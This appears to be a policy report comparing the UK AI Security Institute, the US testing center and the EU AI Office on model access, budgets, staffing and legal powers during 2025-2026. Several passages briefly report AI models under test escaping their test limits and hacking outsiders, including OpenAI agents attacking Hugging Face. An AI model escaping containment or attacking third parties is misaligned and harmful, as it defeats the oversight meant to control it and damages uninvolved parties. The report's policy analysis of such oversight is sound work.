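Leading AI companies agreed to pre-deployment testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Within months, Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee was concerned by a Politico story that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

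The US center also relies on agreements. In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the center access to major new models before and after release, and the center signed further testing agreements in May 2026. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government encourage independent or official audits of certain closed models and require them "where authority exists". The government had no authority to require pre-deployment testing by the center.

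AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model or disclose what it knows about one. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people who can consult intelligence agencies about how attackers work, and they can tell customers that a government has examined their model. But they also risk delays, leaks and embarrassing results. A company has most to lose when it expects its model to do badly, so the models it withholds may be the ones that most need testing. AISI has tested more than 30 models, but that total leaves out any it requested and did not get.

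### The dispute of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, the US government had begun to control who could use the most capable American models. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), government action took two of them offline worldwide for 18 days in June. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

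British MPs on the science committee warned on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies important to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited American restrictions on models from both companies.

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI still tested another American company's model that week, OpenAI's Astra, which came out on 3 September.

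More models followed on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

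A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. The official also said the policy existed "because they're American companies" and applied to every new frontier model. But AISI tested Astra in the week of its release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American testers had already finished testing it.

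Much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources. Politico relied on the senior official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official, whom Stan does not name, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything. The evidence about Mythos 5.1 is stronger, because Anthropic announced the restrictions itself and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

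On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, wrote that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan privately lobbied for it. Butcher called the original instruction an order, while Politico called it a request.

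Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But Britain's AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for about three weeks when Politico's story appeared, so it lacked access to that model for at least five weeks. During that time, selected American organisations could use the model, which was powerful at cyber tasks, but AISI could not examine it.

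### Skill cannot replace access

None of the reasons the official gave Politico concerned the quality of AISI's staff. The official did not mention the July incident, in which models under test at AISI attacked outsiders, though it would have been an obvious excuse. AISI would still not have received Mythos 5.1 if it had doubled its technical staff over the summer, because Britain had no legal right to the model and too little bargaining power to obtain it without one. This seriously limits what a government can do, but it does not show that governments cannot acquire expertise.

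Expertise affects access indirectly. Companies have more reason to share models with testers who find faults their own staff missed, and AISI's record of finding such faults probably helped Narayan argue for restoring access. Long interruptions in access could also weaken the team, because early access helps AISI recruit, and researchers who see only older models will gradually lose touch with how new ones behave.

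A team without early access can still do useful work. AISI could have tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer once the model was on sale, though too late to influence the launch. AISI can study open-weight models at any time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to develop other strengths, including research on how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They suggest it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Ministers would not have learned from any of this how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was, because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale.

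### British proposals for legal powers

British governments have considered AI legislation for years, but by November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that an earlier government was drafting to deal with the public-safety risks of frontier models.

In September, in the letter that criticised Matt Clifford's two jobs, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Its immediate concern was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Three days after the letter, Narayan made a statement to Parliament but announced no power over access to models. On 23 September he told another committee that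 the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)).

In October Narayan prepared a speech warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, he planned to announce a measure requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Such reports could help the government respond to attacks but would not give AISI a model to test. A more drastic private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors.

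In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Other gaps included the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to stop a release. The powers to access a model and to stop its release depend on each other, because officials need enough access to identify a dangerous model, and a right to test achieves less if nobody can act on the result.

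AISI's two directors then sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). He also wrote to the committee about AI that day (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

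On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that this would be "counterproductive" and that no single country could pass such a law for itself (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

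### What a British law could achieve

Reynolds was talking mainly about whether people in Britain could use frontier models, not whether AISI could test them before release. Britain had already lost some pre-release access without passing any law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee cooperation. His warning could still be right, since a company that willingly shares models for voluntary testing might refuse if testing were compulsory.

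Parliament could make an AISI test a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. A company could then submit the model, launch it in Britain later than elsewhere or stay out of the market. It would have reason to submit if it expected to earn more in Britain than it would lose through testing, delay and the precedent set for other governments. Britain's market is much smaller than America's, so some companies might refuse, expecting Parliament to back down.

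This kind of law could coexist with an American demand to test first. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could have waited for the US review, given the model to AISI and launched it in Britain last. The extra scrutiny would have delayed access for British customers, including security teams that wanted the model to defend their own networks. The law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain, and a criminal using it abroad could still have attacked a British hospital.

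Parliament could instead require any developer with a British office to hand over models and records, whether or not it sold the models in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic employs researchers there, so the law would have some force. But the committee noted that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. If the US government told an American company not to comply, a British fine might not persuade it to, and the company could move its British staff elsewhere.

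Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against Britain acting alone than against compulsory testing in general. A group of countries would have more bargaining power, and the European Union, with its larger market, already has legal powers over developers. Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safety standards. That would take time, and it would give AISI a dependable right of access to American models only with American support.

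The United States could legislate more easily because the leading Western developers are already under its jurisdiction. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would give independent examiners a continuing presence inside AI companies (the last row of the table), modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements to legislation. In the autumn, the companies and the White House released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards self-regulation.

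Even without a testing statute, the White House can influence companies through export controls and other powers. RUSI, a British defence think tank, observes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that an American executive order reinforces the state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else. RUSI treats this as separate from access for independent evaluators and for companies that want to use models to defend themselves. Washington's bargaining power has given its own testers first access, and in September it also let the White House keep Britain's testers out.

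### Whether private regulators would have a right of access

A licence alone would not entitle a private regulator to see any company's models. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a company could avoid examination by not joining. Hadfield and Clark's scheme is compulsory, but somebody would still have to decide how much access a regulator gets. The government could make a minimum level of access a condition of every licence, and the company and its regulator could settle the details in their contract.

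A legislature could copy the same clauses on early access, safeguards and records into a statute for AISI or the US center. The main difference with private regulators is that companies could choose among them, and might choose the one that asked for the least access. To prevent this, the government would have to set the minimum access itself, which requires officials who know why a tester needs 59 attempts instead of ten.

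The autumn dispute is poor evidence for Hadfield and Clark's argument that companies would share more with a private regulator. Anthropic had shared earlier models with AISI, and nobody reported that it stopped because it distrusted the institute. The pressure came from the US government, whose stated concern about securing American systems first would apply equally to a private tester in London. A private American tester might have kept its access in September, but the US government's own center presumably did too.

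## Budgets and political control

In September 2026 the White House had enough influence over AI companies to keep new models from British testers. Yet the US government spends far less on its own testing body than Britain does. During 2026 the American body lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its findings and stopped hiring. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a government cannot find experts or will not pay for them or listen to them, so it is important to know why the American body has had these troubles.

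### What each institute receives

The Associated Press story on ABC News put the US center's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Congress's explanatory statement for the 2026 fiscal year, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, allots "up to $10,000,000" to the center. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. On these official figures, AISI's budget is nearly nine times the center's, roughly consistent with the AP story.

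The center's $10 million does not include a second source of money. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology, began a $10 million investment in NIST's AI evaluations. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* records that NIST has committed about $6.2 million of it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes the money as a loan to the center split across two years. That brings the center's funding for the year to about $15 million, about a sixth of AISI's. But the loan will run out, so the first $10 million is a better guide to what the center can rely on.

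The $55 million figure that people sometimes quote is the minimum NIST must spend, under the explanatory statement, on all its AI research and measurement, including work by other parts of the agency. The center itself can receive at most $10 million.

| Annual amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress allotted to the US center for 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan |
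| $20 million | What the main House bill would authorise for the center |
| At least $55 million | All AI research and measurement at NIST |
| About $88 million (£66 million) | AISI |
| About $100 million | What the bill's sponsor thinks the center will need |

The two budgets cover slightly different things. AISI's includes grants to outside researchers and tests bought from contractors, while the US center gets help from other federal agencies that does not appear in its budget. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, so its funding per person is at most about twice the center's.

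The center's budget was already small before President Trump returned to office. It received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years as well, FedScoop reported, although the models it had to test became far more capable over that time.

Congress did find money for other things at NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the agency's total funding rose by $690 million in 2026, to $1.85 billion. About $663 million of the 2026 total was for earmarks, outside projects that members of Congress chose, while NIST's own research funding fell by $13 million. Raising the center's funding to AISI's level would have cost another $78 million, about 12 per cent of the earmarks.

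### Why wide support has not produced more money

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors the main bill on the center, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it would need "closer to $100 million a year". That is ten times the center's present budget and slightly more than AISI's. He had acknowledged at a committee meeting the month before that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed.

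Few people in the debate disagree with him that the center's funding should rise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". The committee's Republican chairman, Babin, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the proposed amendments would allow. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment to raise the figure to $100 million.

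OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so it probably sees some value in having its products tested. But it also has an interest in a federal body that works by agreement and cannot fine it, especially if the alternative is binding state laws.

Even so, the committee left the bill at $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte withdrew his amendment and that Babin wanted to avoid endangering the bill. Transformer's explanation is that a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The accounts are compatible, since a sponsor might well withdraw an amendment that broke the rules. An authorisation only permits spending, so the appropriators would still decide each year how much the center received, and could keep giving it $10 million.

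### The US center from June 2025 to November 2026

When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it shifted the emphasis from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists the center's new priorities, including spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American models from adversaries. The center kept testing frontier models for national security risks. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also gave it 17 tasks, or less than $600,000 of its annual budget per task.

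The center still had capable people and wanted more. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety, and Transformer wrote that many people thought the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In the March 2026 presentation, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal battle with the company, which had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In the department's account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap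 Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, officials picked someone else while Burns was still completing his onboarding, and one of them thanked him for his willingness to serve.

On either account, the government found an experienced researcher from a frontier company who was willing to take the job, then turned him away. The White House reportedly objected to Burns because of its dispute with Anthropic, whereas the usual worry about such recruits is that they will favour their old employer.

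His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, soon after he took over, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

In June the government took Anthropic's most capable models offline. The center appears to have tested one of them days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision and that it resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described some of the same rivalries, including a clash between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

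That month the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. An executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers.

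Security is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. A detailed public report on which model is best at breaking into networks could help criminals choose one, and AISI also keeps the details of its most dangerous tests private. The argument is much weaker for withholding results about propaganda. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. The AI Action Plan had called for this research and for its publication "as appropriate".

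Members of Congress from both parties began asking about the missing reports before August, the date ABC News gives. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. He argued that the center's public comparisons of American and Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to justify the blocked reports, the missing web pages and the removal of both directors. He also mentioned an exception to the halt, a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published in July.

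Fall had left by then. His resignation became public on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported a department official's claim that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Khanna treats Fall as another director whom the White House forced out. The official's account is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which praised Fall as the scientific leader the center needed and, as MeriTalk quoted it, did not suggest that his appointment was temporary.

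NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director while continuing to run NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

On 30 September NIST updated the center's careers page, which listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time". The page gives no reason, but a lack of money, the change of name or uncertainty about the center's future could each explain it. A lack of suitable applicants is less likely, because an agency that cannot fill its posts normally keeps advertising them.

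### Two views of White House control

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news website The Information, which did not name the three. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

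In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's website still described it as a research unit that reports to NIST's director. Its leaders may therefore answer in practice to people outside the formal chain of command.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings, perhaps to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. She and other critics did not point to a known case of the White House rewriting a result. But the White House had reportedly already removed a director because of where he used to work, and staff may hesitate to send it bad news about a company it favours. The center also publishes so little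 that outsiders would struggle to notice if a finding changed.

Others think the move could make the center more prominent and better funded. The events of June support the claim about prominence, since the center's place in the Commerce Department had given it little say over Anthropic's models. Kratsios, one of the officials who would oversee the three, had also publicly backed more resources. However, Congress sets the budget, so closer ties to the White House would increase funding only if the administration asked for more money and persuaded Congress to provide it.

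Influence would also depend on who else was competing for the president's attention. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a new task force that brings together federal work on AI. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Three officials from a small testing body would be junior by comparison.

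A testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish criticism. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office. Transformer cites such links as one reason for AISI's influence. AISI kept publishing critical findings about leading models throughout, so the American halt in publication was a choice and not a necessary condition of access to power.

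### What a law would protect

Obernolte argued at a House hearing in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and Kratsios agreed that Congress should put the center into law, MeriTalk reported. Democrats want this too. A bill by Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, devotes a subtitle to the center.

Obernolte's bill would stop a president from abolishing the center by executive order, but it would have prevented few of the events of 2026. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Commerce secretary appoints the director and could dismiss that person a few days later. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to. The bill gives the center no power to regulate, and the section expires after five years.

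Some of its other provisions would be more useful. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so the center's leaders could advise the White House without taking jobs there. The Commerce secretary would also have to report the center's staffing gaps to Congress each year, which would show whether it lacked applicants or permission to hire them.

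Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the center, move it out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This arrangement is close to a regulatory market. But another part of the draft, which would override many state AI laws, went too far for most Democrats, and the bill had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

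### AISI under three prime ministers

AISI has also had plenty of disruption. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it eight months before Keir Starmer's Labour government took office. In February 2025, four months before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, Labour changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's. DSIT called AISI's name change a "reset". A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament confirmed that AISI would keep testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

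In 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer and broke up AISI's parent department. That year AISI also lost its chief scientist, its full-time chief technology officer and, for a time, access to some unreleased models. It also had to suspend its riskiest tests after its own safety failure. Any of these events could have given ministers an excuse to shrink AISI.

| Event | AISI | The US center |
|---|---|---|
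| Change of government | Labour kept it in 2024 | Trump kept it in 2025 |
| "Safety" dropped from the name | February 2025; testing and publication continued | June 2025; testing and publication continued for a year |
| Temporary leadership | Interim director from September 2025 | Acting director from July 2026, who also runs NIST |
| Move towards the centre of government | Whole institute now in the Cabinet Office | Three senior officials reportedly moving to the White House |
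| Published assessments of models | Continued through 2026 | Mostly stopped in June 2026 |

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* under an interim director, Adam Beaumont. A temporary director can therefore run a productive institute if he has the time and the government's support. Beaumont also knew the security officials who use AISI's findings, because he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

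Leung's departure shows the same continuity. Burnham and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her in the Cabinet Office announcement, and she stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Burnham had inherited her from his predecessor and could have replaced her with an adviser who had no connection to AISI.

AISI's position is less secure than this record suggests. Like the US center, it had no statute of its own, and it says it has "long-term resourcing commitments" but hasn't published the amounts. It also has not yet faced a new government determined to undo its predecessor's AI policy, as the US center did under Trump. Labour and the Conservatives both supported AISI, and the change from Starmer to Burnham was within one party.

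### Unable or unwilling

Governments can lack expertise because experts will not work for them or because politicians do not sustain the bodies that employ experts. Comparing the two institutes helps to separate these explanations because both began in late 2023 or soon after, do similar tests and rely on voluntary agreements with the same companies.

If the supply of experts were decisive, the American center should be stronger than AISI. Most of the leading Western AI companies are in the United States, and the center has an office near several of them. Its recruitment is harder because it has lower pay limits than AISI and generally cannot employ foreigners, but Congress or the president could change those rules for a body of this size.

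The order of events also suggests a political cause. The center recruited respected researchers before its troubles began. Its hiring stopped six months after NIST had asked how to recruit faster. Its assessments stopped appearing while its staff, according to two people Transformer interviewed, were still testing models. The administration had the expertise but used it less and let the public see less of it. Some of the testing may have moved to the NSA, whose specialists are also public employees, so the center's decline does not mean the US government as a whole knows less about AI.

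A Republican chairman, a senior Democrat, the bill's sponsor and the president's science adviser all said the center should have more money, but its budget stayed at $10 million. "Unwilling" is therefore an imperfect description of Congress, and the episode fits Dean Ball's complaint that legislatures underfund the bodies they claim to support. His complaint is a serious objection to relying on Congress, but it concerns budgeting rather than the state's ability to attract or judge experts. Britain has a smaller economy, yet its Parliament and ministers have paid for a much larger institute.

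Britain has built a competent team for testing frontier models, which disproves the claim that no state can. The United States built such a team and then neglected it. Two countries are too few to establish how governments usually behave, but they show that a premise about "governments" in general is too broad. Whether the premise holds for a particular country depends on its politics as well as its labour market.

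Private regulators would avoid part of this problem, since they would be funded by fees and a president could not dismiss their directors so easily. But they would still need licences from a public body. Under the Great American AI Act, that body would be the US center. A White House that can remove the center's director because of where the director used to work could also pressure the center over which auditors to license.

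## The European Union and other countries

The European Union's AI Office can order AI companies to give it access to their models and fine those that refuse, while AISI and the US center can only ask for access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), and placed it in its digital department, DG CONNECT. Because the AI Office enforces a law, its hiring record shows more directly than AISI's whether a regulator of frontier models can find the experts it needs.

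### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the duties. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

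These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A recent amendment postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

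The office can now demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and make a developer reduce a risk. In serious cases it can seek to have the model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to provide information.

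The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, according to a Ukrainian news report (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are early steps. The Commission says it prefers to settle matters in technical talks with developers and will use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

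The law may be weakest in pre-release testing, where AISI's voluntary agreements have been most useful. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office's legal right of access may therefore not let it see a model as early as AISI normally does.

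### How many people enforce the law

In early 2024 the Commission expected the office to need about 100 people, 80 of them from outside the Commission. It had set aside no extra money for them in the EU's long-term budget, Euronews (2024) reported. A year later the office had about 85 staff, of whom around 30 worked on the AI Act, according to an article in European Business Review.

By autumn 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160. In July 2026 a Commission official put the number at 145 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office had grown, but more than six months after the deadline it was still about 15 people short of its target.

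Only about half of the 145 staff work in the two units closest to enforcement, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The others promote AI in fields such as health care and robotics, or coordinate policy. Counts of the safety unit vary slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts it at 36 people, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 40.

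Virkkunen added that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By her figures, the unit has roughly 20 to 40 technical staff, and the compliance unit may employ a few more. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100.

Outsiders have called for a much larger staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units, nearly three times the current 72. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)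 described them as an expansion already under way.

### Contracts, pay and nationality

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises one-year contracts that the office can extend to a total of six years. In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs, presumably much the same posts. AISI's exceptional appointments start at two years, so the EU offers less security at first but might keep a good researcher for longer.

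The call is for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and does not give a number for each. The technical profile is well designed. It is for people who can test models, attack their safeguards or protect their weights from theft, and they do not need to know EU policy.

The formal conditions exclude many such people. Applicants must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages, one of them thoroughly. They must also register in a central database and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test. The AI Office therefore could not hire an Indian engineer, though AISI could, or a French engineer who spoke only French.

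Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs that will start during 2027, so successful applicants could wait four to fifteen months to begin. Transformer, citing Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, reported that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and wants the office to grow.

There is also informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few AI experts and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

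The office's job adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, or roughly £41,000 to £90,000. The top of that range falls in the middle of AISI's Level 4, two levels below its senior researchers. EU staff pay little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than it looks. But the Commission has no equivalent of AISI's technical talent allowance, and its rigid pay scales leave managers little room to improve an offer.

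Even so, the AI Office has hired some very good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford, and others came from Google and AISI. At least two people had moved in the other direction by autumn 2025. These few moves are weak evidence that the AI Office and AISI compete for the same researchers.

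The office's researchers also do original research. In February 2026, *Science* published a paper they wrote with the Commission's research service on how to learn enough about a model's risks without demanding excessive tests (Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026)).

### Two leadership posts that stayed empty

The AI safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. In December 2025 the Commission gave the job to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

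The lead scientific adviser, whose main task is to guide the testing of general-purpose models, took even longer to find. Applications closed in December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May, despite dozens of applications. At one stage the Commission looked for a candidate among its own officials, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that the office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified scientist to lead them.

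The Commission announced Alessandro Abate as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor around the start of enforcement in August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed. Abate is professor of verification and control at Oxford, where he studies how to check that systems with an element of chance behave as intended, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. AISI, by contrast, recruited Geoffrey Irving within about two months of its founding.

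The Commission has not explained why its search took 20 months. It had dozens of applicants, so a shortage of scientists cannot fully explain the delay. The Commission may have rejected them all as unsuitable, lost the best ones to faster employers or been unable to agree on a choice. Only the first of these reasons would clearly support the premise that there is an expertise gap.

### Buying in what the office cannot hire

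Like AISI, the AI Office pays outsiders for technical help. In 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender for six contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the contracts each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. The sixth pays for software to run evaluations. If all six last three years, as the weapons contract does, the office will spend about €3 million a year, roughly half the annual value of AISI's seven larger contracts.

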